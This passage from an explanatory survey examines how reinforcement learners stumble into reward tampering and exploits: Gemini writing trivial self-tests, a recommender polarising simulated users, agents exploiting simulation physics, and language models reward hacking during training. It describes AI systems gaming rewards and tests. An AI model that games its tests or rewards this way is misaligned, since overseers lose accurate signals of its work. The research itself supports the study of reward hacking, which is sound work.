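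The same paper's coding experiment shows how such a strategy can develop. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and received a reward if they were correct, however little they covered. It then wrote a program and received a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed. Ordinary policy-gradient training also counted the program's later score toward the reward for writing the tests.

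After 300 to 400 training steps, the model was already writing narrower tests than a model trained one step at a time. For example, in a problem about capitalising the words in a sentence, every test input was a single word or empty. After about 500 training steps, the model repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it chose a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, while the one-step model wrote a program that sorted the list.

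The model was pretrained, so this doesn't isolate the effect of blind search. But delayed credit alone would produce the same gradual change, because slightly narrower tests raise the later score slightly and training makes them more common.

### Changing a user's preferences

The preparatory moves described so far change objects or tests, but Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that can change a person. In each episode, it recommends 30 political articles to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and is rewarded for clicks.

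Each simulated user has a hidden probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for both centrist and right-wing ones. A "moderate left" user starts at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, in the same order. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist starts at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. When the recommender shows a user an article from the opposite side, the user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans simplified this rule from studies of polarisation on social media.

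For a recommender that counts only the next click, showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user is a mistake. Over 30 recommendations it can be profitable. A strong left user shown only left-wing articles clicks 12 times on average. If the user has reached the maximum of 0.75 after $m$ right-wing articles, the expected total is at least

$$0.1\,m + 0.75\,(30-m)$$

which is more than 12 for any $m$ up to 16. The recommender could spend over half the episode on articles the user mostly ignores and still come out ahead, leaving aside discounting and the time it takes to find out what the user likes.

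The learner was tabular Q-learning, which has no model of the user and receives only a record of how its recommendations performed. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose it over a deep network because it is guaranteed to converge. They tested the trained recommender on 10,000 episodes for each type of user and compared its reward with that of two other recommenders. One chose at random, and the other experimented for the first third of the episode and then kept to the source with the most clicks.

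The learned policy polarised every type of user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the episode trying centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, before exploiting the user's now stronger preference for left-wing ones. Presumably neither side counts as opposed to a centrist, so the policy had nothing to gain from polarising them.

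This is strong evidence that Q-learning can assign value to giving up reward now for more reward much later, when the gain comes through a change it cannot observe directly. It is weaker evidence about how real users respond, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation and tested only whether a learner would exploit it.

They also argue that the behaviour is not reward tampering, because the reward function counts clicks correctly throughout and the user is part of the environment that the recommender acts on. They call it transition tampering, because the recommender changes how its later recommendations lead to clicks. If a designer wants clicks to measure how well articles suit the user's original interests, the observed reward does differ from the true reward, but the simulation has no separate score for how well articles suit those interests.

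One remedy for a recommender that changes its users' preferences is to reward it for the clicks that a model of each user's earlier preferences would predict, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a recommender would also serve users poorly when they develop new interests on their own. To avoid this, the designer would have to distinguish natural changes in preference from those the recommender caused.

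### Selection among short-sighted learners

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 ought to prevent all these strategies, but designers often run several learners and keep the best. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and an outer loop occasionally replaces the poor performers with altered copies of the good ones. Because the outer loop compares results over a whole stretch of training, the comparison includes the delayed effects of earlier actions.

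Suppose a learner can either work, for a reward of 1, or prepare, which earns nothing now but adds 3 to the reward at the next step, whatever the learner does then. The updates of a myopic learner always favour work, because it brings 1 more at once. Yet a learner that prepares with probability $q$ averages

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot 3 = 1 + 2q$$

per step. If one learner prepares on 20% of steps and another on 10%, perhaps only because the second has learned faster, their averages are 1.4 and 1.2. An outer loop that compares the two over 10 steps will prefer the one that prepares more about 73% of the time. Over 100 steps, it will do so about 98% of the time.

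Each learner's own updates make preparation rarer, but selection copies the learners that still prepare. If selection is strong enough, the population can end up preparing regularly, even though each learner counts only the reward from the current step. Selection may also favour low learning rates, because a slow learner takes longer to stop preparing.

Krueger and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour, such as a recommender changing which users it serves. They call the incentive to cause such a change hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A designer may want it to stay hidden, but a different training regime can reveal it. They found that population-based training can lead to "high levels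 of failure", meaning that learners begin to pursue the influence the designer wanted them to ignore.

One of their test environments was a content recommender whose behaviour changed the mix of users. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the learners in this work, simple neural networks under population-based training, do not resemble the deep reinforcement learning used in current recommender systems. That limits what the result implies about deployed recommenders, but the selection effect does not depend on the kind of network, because the outer loop uses only the total reward.

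A researcher who tries several settings for a myopic learner and keeps the run with the highest observed reward is also acting as an outer loop. This selection is weaker because it happens only once, but it still favours runs that happened to influence their later reward. Choosing between runs by true reward would avoid this, if true reward could be measured separately.

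## How often exploration finds a way to tamper

A learner can credit the earlier actions in a tampering sequence only after it has completed the sequence by accident. The time until this first happens depends mainly on the length of the sequence and how random the learner's behaviour is.

Suppose tampering needs one exact sequence of $d$ actions, and the learner chooses among $A$ actions at each step. A learner that acts entirely at random makes the right choice with probability $1/A$ each time. An epsilon-greedy learner whose best-rated action always leads elsewhere makes the right choice only on a random step, so with probability $\epsilon/A$. The chance that one attempt succeeds is therefore

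$$P_{\text{random}} = \left(\frac{1}{A}\right)^d \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{greedy}} = \left(\frac{\epsilon}{A}\right)^d$$

The table gives the average number of attempts per success with four actions.

| Length of the sequence | Random play | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 64,000 | 64 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | 102 million | 10 trillion |

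The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-P)^N$. Most of the REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps, enough for 20 million attempts of five steps each. If each attempt had a 1 in 102 million chance of tampering, the chance of it happening at least once during training would be about 18%.

Assuming that only one exact sequence works is strict. On an open grid, ten different sequences of five moves lead to a square three steps up and two to the right, so the learner finds that square about ten times sooner than if only one sequence led there.

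### Exploration that fades

Designers usually lower $\epsilon$ as training goes on, which concentrates the accidents at the start. If $\epsilon$ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over $N$ attempts, the expected number of successes is

$$\frac{N}{A^d\,(d+1)}$$

For a five-step sequence, half of these successes come in the first 11% of the schedule. Rainbow's exploration in the tomato world followed nearly this pattern, so it did most of its blind searching early, when it had learned little about watering.

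A faster schedule can rule out discovery almost completely. Suppose $\epsilon = 1/t$ in episode $t$, the learner gets one attempt per episode, and tampering takes two steps with four actions each. The chance of success in episode $t$ is $1/(4t)^2$, and the chance of ever succeeding is at most the sum over all episodes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{16\,t^2} = \frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 0.103$$

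The exact figure is $1 - 2\sqrt{2}/\pi$, or just under 10%. More than half of it comes from the first episode, in which the learner acts at random. A learner that doesn't find the tamper early will probably never find it, even if it runs forever.

Q-learning's convergence guarantee doesn't apply here, because with this schedule the learner doesn't keep trying every action in every state. Lowering $\epsilon$ separately for each state, according to how often the learner has visited it, would restore the guarantee, since a rarely visited state would keep a high $\epsilon$. But with $\epsilon$ equal to 1 divided by the number of visits, the learner would still need about three trillion episodes for an even chance of discovering the two-step tamper. A guarantee of eventual discovery therefore doesn't mean that discovery is likely in a training run of realistic length.

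### What shortens the odds

Kumar and colleagues list several conditions that make accidental tampering more likely. They don't measure any of these conditions, but most have a clear effect on the formula.

Tampering takes fewer actions when each action has a larger effect. If an agent's actions are instructions to a lower-level controller, one instruction may set off a long series of small movements. Suppose the learner had a fifth action that carried out all five moves of the tampering sequence. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, it would take this action by chance once in 50 steps on average.

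The odds also improve if the equipment that produces the feedback lies on the way to the task, because the learner then already prefers some of the actions that tampering requires. An epsilon-greedy learner takes its best-rated action with probability $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/A$, which is 0.925 in the example. If three of the five steps to tampering are best-rated actions, the odds improve from 1 in 102 million to about 1 in 2,000. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be harder to avoid when an agent has to talk to its supervisor than when it only handles inanimate objects.

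Training only on previously collected data protects the feedback much as keeping the equipment out of reach does, because the agent doesn't act while it learns. But Kumar and colleagues expect real projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would give the agent a chance to tamper again.

Running copies of an agent in parallel doesn't change the odds that any one attempt finds a way to tamper, but it allows many more attempts per hour. If the copies share a network, as those of R2D2 did, an accident in one changes the behaviour of all. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) increased the number of parallel games of Super Mario Bros. from 128 to 2,048. Over the same number of updates, the agent explored much more of the game, discovering 11 levels and several secret rooms. It also used 16 times as much experience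 per update, so the comparison doesn't show that it searched more efficiently.

Generalisation also helps an agent find a way to tamper. If the reward blocks stood somewhere new in every episode, a tabular learner would have to discover the tampering separately for each arrangement, whereas a neural network could apply what it learned from one arrangement to the next. Generalisation may also make the first accidental tampering happen sooner, because an agent that has learned to pick up apples might pick up a block if its network represents the two similarly.

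### Bonuses for novelty

A bonus for unfamiliar states changes the search more than any of these. A learner that never repeated a failed five-step sequence would need at most 1,024 attempts, compared with 102 million on average for the epsilon-greedy learner. If every wrong move led straight back to familiar states, the learner would need at most 20 attempts, four for each step. A real bonus guides the search much less precisely, but it can still lead a learner to a sequence that random actions fail to find.

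Burda and colleagues showed this in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, and its only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Ordinary PPO never found the goal in their trials. With a curiosity bonus, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

Their bonus came from a network that tried to predict what the agent would observe next. The worse the prediction, the larger the bonus:

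$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = -\log p\bigl(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ is a network that condenses an image into a shorter description. In practice the researchers used the squared error of the prediction, which behaves similarly.

An agent with this bonus isn't strictly model-free, because it trains a predictor of what its actions cause. But it doesn't use the predictor to plan. It still has to try an action before PPO can use the bonus to make that action more likely, so the bonus makes exploration less random without predicting the task reward. A bonus based on visit counts needs no predictor.

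The prediction bonus has a well-known weakness, the noisy TV problem. The agent earns no bonus from a corridor it has learned to predict. But the maze might also contain a television that switches to one of 16 pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can't know which picture will come next, so each press earns an average bonus of $\ln 16$, or about 2.8, however long the agent watches.

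Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze. It drastically slowed learning, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) used a similar maze in which the agent could watch television from anywhere. Agents with a bonus based on prediction error earned their highest bonuses from the television, while PPO without a bonus was unaffected.

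An agent that spends its time changing channels on the television is less likely to reach the equipment that produces its task reward. But if disturbing that equipment had unpredictable results, the agent would seek it out as it does the television, even before any task reward followed. Metoyer points out that the television is also a source of reward that the agent controls and that does nothing for the task, much like the reset action in his experiments.

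In one experiment, two curiosity-driven agents playing Pong earned a bonus for unpredictable observations and nothing for winning. They learned to sustain increasingly long rallies, until the Atari emulator malfunctioned, cycling through random background colours and no longer responding to their actions. Pursuing the bonus led them to a part of the simulation that its designers had never expected anyone to reach, though neither agent had a representation of the emulator's limits.

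*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that count-based bonuses, which depend on how often the agent has visited each state, reliably avoided the noisy television in a set of simple gridworlds. But counting isn't feasible when there are very many distinct states. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem. It proposes rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error, so that noise the agent can't learn to predict earns no bonus.

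The designer's choice of what to count also matters. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave agents a count-based bonus in a room with movable boxes. The agents moved the boxes most when the count included only the boxes' positions. They moved them much less when it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. In REALab, a bonus based on counts of the blocks' positions would directly reward the agent for moving the blocks that store its reward.

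### Sparse rewards

Sparse rewards, which most behaviour does not earn, protect against tampering when the tampering itself is rarely rewarded. If the first four moves of a five-move tampering sequence earn the same as other moves, a learner that has completed three of them has been given no more incentive to continue than one that has completed none. In REALab, by contrast, even a clumsy push of the base block in the right direction earns some reward, and the learner can improve on it.

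A sparse reward for the task has the reverse effect. In the two-action example, a single accidental tamper was enough if it came before the learner had learned its task, and a learner that never succeeds at its task remains vulnerable to this. Ordinary PPO never reached the goal in the nine-room maze, so if the maze had offered an easy way to tamper, no reward from the goal would have competed with it.

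*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that all training runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking on a hard set of problems. On an easier set, only 60% of such runs did, and the hacking began significantly later. Correct answers were more common on the easier problems, so the model could earn reward honestly more often. A further experiment made the reward denser but gave no clear result, so there is stronger evidence that easier tasks reduce hacking than that denser rewards do in general.

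The difficulty of the task may therefore matter as much as the difficulty of tampering. Giving a learner a harder task may make tampering more likely, even if the reward equipment stays the same.

### Physics exploits in hide-and-seek

The longest well-documented search of this kind took place in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and $-1$ otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and during the first 40% the seekers couldn't move and no agent received a reward. The agents trained with PPO against copies of themselves.

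After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the space. The researchers thought the agents would find no further strategies.

By 380 million episodes, however, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This works because the simulation lets an agent push itself even when it isn't standing on the ground, and if the agent holds on to the box underneath it, the box moves too. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, says it didn't know that the environment allowed some of the strategies that appeared.

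At 240 steps per episode, 380 million episodes come to about 91 billion steps. A timed run took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps away. At the same speed, the 380 million episodes needed for box riding would take about four days. An exploit that takes hundreds of millions of episodes to find may therefore appear within a week if the simulation is fast enough.

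The timings depended heavily on the setup. With batches a quarter or an eighth of the normal size, training never reached the ramp-locking stage in the episodes allowed. Less variation between episodes also led to fewer stages. Not all of the 380 million episodes were spent searching for a lucky sequence of actions, because seekers had little reason to ride boxes until the hiders had locked the ramps away. By then, the seekers already knew how to use ramps.

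Box riding is good evidence that trial and error can find an exploit that takes several unrewarded steps and that the designers hadn't foreseen. It isn't reward tampering, though, since the game still determined correctly who could see whom. Competition probably helped. Each time the hiders improved, the seekers' usual strategy earned less, so a new strategy didn't have to earn as much to replace it. A learner with a fixed task and a satisfactory honest strategy has no such pressure.

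### Settling on the first strategy that works

Language models start training with far more skill than a learner that acts at random, which can narrow their search. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of four safety gridworlds. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that makes several attempts from the same starting point and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

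In one world, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward only if a supervisor is present. The shortcut lowers the hidden score either way. The models soon settled on the shortcut, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In the boat race, the models moved back and forth over one arrow, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

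Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. The models can read the map and head for the nearest reward, so they settle on an early strategy before trying a safer one. Neither assigning credit to individual steps nor showing the models more of their own history helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A small bonus for randomness had no effect in three of the four worlds, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

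In these two worlds, though, better exploration might not have changed much. The shortcut in Absent Supervisor earns more observed reward than the safe route, as Metoyer notes, so a learner that had tried both would still have preferred the shortcut. In the boat race, a much larger model that completed laps without this training had an observed reward of 24, barely above the 22 for moving back and forth, so the smaller models had little observed reward to gain by switching to laps.

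Island Navigation demonstrates lock-in better, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent loses 1 per step and should walk to a goal without entering the water. Most of the models mistook water for the goal. Entering it ended the episode quickly, which lost less reward than wandering about, so training strengthened the mistake. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, about 45, and was possible throughout training. One run of the largest model learned to reach it, but others did not.

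If a learner can miss a higher honest reward in this way, it can also miss a higher reward from tampering. GRPO makes this more likely once the learner's behaviour has become uniform. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, none is above average and the reward has no effect on the update. These experiments used groups of four, so if each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering, tampering would appear in about 0.4% of groups.

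This protection is untested, because the researchers didn't train any model in the tomato world, where the bucket makes tampering possible. Their tests of models without that training suggest that the result could depend on how a model behaves before training. One large Qwen model's observed and hidden scores were both 5.01, as they would be if it never used the bucket, but GPT-5-mini's observed score was already well above its hidden one. Lock-in might keep the Qwen model watering tomatoes, but it would more likely keep GPT-5-mini using the bucket.

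### How rare an exploit can be

Studies from 2026 have begun to measure how a rare exploit becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected more than 19.3 million answers from 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems in environments with known loopholes. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers exploit a loophole.

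Models that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. Some models that hardly hacked at first found a loophole during training and were soon using it most of the time. Repeated runs with the same settings also reached the onset at different times, which is consistent with the earlier calculations for a process that starts with a few accidents.

Raising the number of answers per problem, within a range of 16 to 64, made hacking start at an earlier training step. If a hack has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one is 1.6% among 16 answers and 6.2% among 64. But a step with 64 answers uses four times as many attempts as a step with 16, so the learner may not have needed fewer attempts overall.

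Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset. It keeps a set of probabilities $S_t$ for correct, hacking and other answers to each problem, and updates them after each batch of answers $B_t$. In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\,S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The first term multiplies the existing probabilities, so it can't raise a probability of 0. The second adds to them, so a hack found on one problem can become likely on another where it has never occurred. After fitting on ten runs of a small model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for five actual training runs with the target settings. The simulator's success suggests that generalisation between problems is regular enough to predict, although the study used only two loopholes.

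An exploit's frequency matters less if the exploit regularly accompanies good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from another language model. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and separately recorded the score without the bonus.

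They calculated an odds ratio for each feature from the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Odds ratio | Training step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
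| Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the more often a feature accompanied success, the sooner it led to hacking. This is probably because training on good answers strengthens everything they have in common, including features unrelated to their quality. Six cases are too few to establish this explanation, but it fits the effect of placing reward equipment on the way to the task.

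Two of the eight combinations of task and feature never led to hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available. In all but one of the other six, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was a strict format that the model could produce in only 66% of attempts even when told to, so a learner that finds an exploit can't always carry it out reliably. These bonuses are flaws in the reward function and involve no tampering, but the learner has to discover them in the same way it would discover tampering.

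None of these studies gives a rate below which an exploit never spreads, but the length of training sets a rough limit. Deng and colleagues collected runs that average about 59,000 answers each. An exploit with an initial rate of 1 in a million would have only about a 6% chance of appearing in any given run, unless training first made it more likely.

Tests before training can't easily rule out such rates. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper with its reward in 100,000 trials. If those trials were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a training run of 59,000 answers would include one or two cases of tampering on average.

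## When tampering, or trying it, has a price

In most of the examples so far, accidental tampering had almost no downside for the learner, so the main question was how soon it would happen. In other cases, the designer may penalize the agent each time it tampers, the agent may have to give up reward from its task, or an attempt may do irreversible harm.

### Charges and forgone reward

In the two-action example, the job pays 1 and tampering pays 5. Suppose the designer subtracts a charge $c$ from the reward each time the agent tampers. With $R$ for the payoff of tampering and $V$ for the value of honest work, the agent eventually switches to tampering if

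$$R - c > V$$

A charge of 3 leaves tampering worth 2, so the switch takes seven accidents instead of three. Any charge above 4 prevents it.

This condition already includes the forgone reward, as $V$. But that reward affects learning only after the agent has experienced it, so an agent that hasn't yet learned its job may learn to tamper even when the net payoff is small. Some agents, such as the language models that graded their own answers, forgo no reward by tampering.

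A penalty for tampering applies only when the designer detects it. If the designer detects only half of all tampers, the average penalty is halved, so in the example the penalty for each detected tamper would have to exceed 8 instead of 4. The penalty must also reach the learner through a channel that tampering can't alter, because an agent that can fix its observed reward at the maximum would otherwise remove the penalty too. Osei's simulation detected every use of the rug, whereas in REALab a penalty from a learned detector failed to stop the tampering.

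### A reward that can pay out only 0.75

Metoyer tested a penalty and forgone reward together. An agent that abandons the task gives up more than half the reward it could earn. The agent learns with PPO in two simulated worlds. In DoorKey, it fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it fetches a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball within 270 steps. It receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for succeeding, with more for finishing sooner.

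The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp things and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount $g$ per step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, and picking up the key or opening the door sets the corresponding need to 0. The drive $D$ is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. At each step the agent receives the fall in its drive as extra reward, or loses reward if the drive has risen.

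Over an episode of $T$ steps these rewards telescope, because every drive value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

Discounting can only lower the total, because each value gets slightly more weight when it is subtracted than when it is added. The reset action sets all three needs to 0, which is one of the drive's possible values, so the limit still holds. An agent that presses reset at the start collects the whole 0.75. Its needs then grow again, and another press recovers only what the agent has lost since the previous one.

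An agent that never finishes the task therefore earns at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. To compare this with doing the task without resets, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per world and replayed it with the needs switched on. At the growth rates used in the tampering experiments, the lowest return on any layout was 1.187 in DoorKey and 1.540 in KeyCorridor. Solutions that included one or two resets earned at least 1.462 on every layout. So the best policy resets its needs once or twice and still does the task. In a smaller grid that Metoyer solved exactly, resetting added only 0.012 to the return at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

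The comparison is limited because Metoyer made it after the experiments had finished, and because it assumes an agent that sees the whole layout, whereas the PPO agent sees only a 7-by-7 window of squares. At a faster growth rate, never used with the reset action, the shortest solution earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts. On those layouts, the agent had to drop the key and pick it up again on the way to earn more than 0.75.

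### Agents that never learned the task

PPO did not find the best policy. The table shows how many times PPO learned the task in 20 training runs for each setting. "Rescaling" means that PPO adjusted the advantages in each batch to a common scale, which is a standard option. The last column gives the median share of steps late in training on which the agent pressed reset.

| World and growth per step | Rescaling | Solved, no reset | Solved, with reset | Steps spent on reset |
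|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 20 | 1 | 6.1% |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 20 | 0 | 9.6% |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 11 | 1 | 27.0% |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 20 | 0 | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 20 | 0 | not given |

The four DoorKey rows add up to the totals of 71 and 2 out of 80. With rescaling on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when it had no needs. Adding the needs at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, and adding the reset action as well cut it to 1.

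Metoyer cautions against concluding that PPO learned to tamper. The near-random policies had a median entropy between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings, where the maximum is 1.946. At the slower growth rate, the agents pressed reset on fewer than the 14.3% of steps expected by chance. The agents are better described as failing to learn the task, while pressing reset at a rate that varies with how fast the needs grow.

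That variation suggests that training had some effect on the pressing. Seven steps after a reset, another press yields a reward of at most 0.006 at the slower growth rate and 0.09 at the faster one, and the agents pressed more often where the reward was larger. Agents for whom the same button did nothing pressed it on between 0% and 8.1% of steps. But most of those agents had learned the task and so had no reason to waste steps on the button, which means that comparing the two groups partly measures skill at the task.

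The agents had much to gain from solving the task. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey policies, their discounted returns averaged about 0.7, less than half of what a good solution earns. The goal was also easy enough to find. The agent reached it at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, and the median first visit came after about 27,000 of the 2 million steps. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and ended without solving the task, only 7 ever achieved a success rate of 10% and then lost at least half of it. For most of these agents, the reward they were giving up had probably never influenced their behaviour much.

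Metoyer's explanation is that near-random behaviour already collects most of the reward available from the needs. The replayed policies collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75. Each press gives reward immediately, while the agent rarely reaches the goal and is rewarded only when it does, so most of PPO's learning signal is about when to press. Metoyer did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is PPO's small bonus for random behaviour, which could strongly affect policies so close to maximum randomness. Every run used the same bonus, so the runs cannot isolate its effect.

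### How large a charge has to be

Metoyer then charged for each press in DoorKey, at the slower growth rate and with rescaling on.

| Charge per press | Runs solved (of 20) | Steps spent on reset | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in every run, although the first press still brings a reward of 0.75. Later presses bring much less. If nothing else relieves the needs, a press $n$ steps after the previous one brings $3(n/160)^2$, which exceeds a penalty of 0.01 after 10 steps but a penalty of 0.1 only after 30. Half of the shortest solutions take 17 steps or fewer, so an agent that knows the route rarely has time for a second press that would outweigh the 0.1 penalty.

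The penalty for pressing the reset button also affects an untrained agent. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which would reduce its reward by 0.91 at the lower penalty and 9.1 at the higher one. The higher figure is far more than the agent could earn from its needs and the goal together. PPO can therefore learn to leave the button alone without first finding the goal, which may be why the penalty worked. Learning was still slower than with no reset button. With a penalty of 0.1, the success rate averaged 0.60 over all of training, compared with 0.90 without the button.

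In the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the charge exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer tested no charges between 0.01 and 0.1, so it's unclear how far above this threshold the charge must be for PPO to learn the task. Metoyer had expected a charge of 0.1 to fail, predicting that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task.

Metoyer is the only author of this preprint, and the experiments did not support 9 of its 23 hypotheses. From the third round of experiments on, Metoyer wrote the predictions before training and published a hash of each file, which changes if anyone edits the text. The timing is self-reported, so a reader can check that a file matches its hash but not that it existed before training. A software fault also left door openings unrewarded during the first episode of each of 16 parallel copies of the world. These problems are unlikely to explain a difference as large as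 2 runs against 71 on the same random seeds, but it is unclear how far the result extends beyond one configuration of PPO and two small worlds.

### Early losses and the hot stove effect

The charges so far have been certain. If tampering sometimes pays and sometimes costs, a learner can give up on it even though it pays more on average. Suppose a lever pays 20 one time in ten and otherwise costs 1. Its average payoff is

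$$0.1 \times 20 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.1$$

which is slightly more than a job that always pays 1. But the first three pulls all lose with a probability of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's entry in the Q-table has then fallen from 0 to $-0.27$, while the job's entry stands at 1. An agent that always takes its best-rated action from then on never pulls the lever again.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. This happens because an agent that overrates the lever keeps pulling it and discovers the mistake, while an agent that underrates the lever stops pulling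 it and learns nothing more about it.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that sampling less after a bad start is enough to produce this effect, so the learner doesn't have to avoid the lever completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The final average is $-0.141$ in expectation and is negative 58.7% of the time, even though the learner simply averages the payoffs it draws. This happens because the one payoff drawn after an unlucky start does little to correct it, while the ten drawn after a lucky start largely offset it.

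Continued exploration helps, but how much depends on the update rule. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent still pulls the lever on one step in twenty and first wins after about 200 steps on average. That win always raises the lever's entry above the job's. After three losses, for example, it raises the entry from $-0.27$ to 1.76. Nine pulls in ten still lose, however, and four losses in a row bring the entry down to 0.81. The agent then returns to its job and again pulls the lever only when exploring.

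A calculation from the update rule shows that, in the long run, the agent rates the lever highest after nearly half of all pulls. When it does, it pulls again almost immediately, but otherwise it waits 20 steps on average before the next pull. The lever is therefore the top-rated action on only about 4% or 5% of steps. Continued exploration isn't enough to make this agent settle on the action with the higher average payoff, because its fixed learning rate gives recent payoffs so much weight.

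If the agent instead kept a plain average of all the lever's payoffs, continued exploration would eventually correct the mistake. Denrell notes that the bias in averages disappears as the number of samples grows. That would take a long time because the payoffs vary so much. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, half the gap between the lever and the job, takes about 16,000 pulls, or about 320,000 steps at one pull every twenty steps.

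Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, describe the same effect for softmax exploration, which never rules out any action. Their learner chooses between a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. It picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times the option's learned value, so a high $\beta$ means little exploration. By a result they credit to earlier work by Denrell, the learner ends up preferring the safe option if

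$$\eta\,(\beta + 1) > 2$$

With a learning rate of 0.5, any $\beta$ above 3 is enough. At $\beta = 3$, a learner with accurate values would choose the risky option 82% of the time, but this learner chooses it only half the time, no matter how long it learns.

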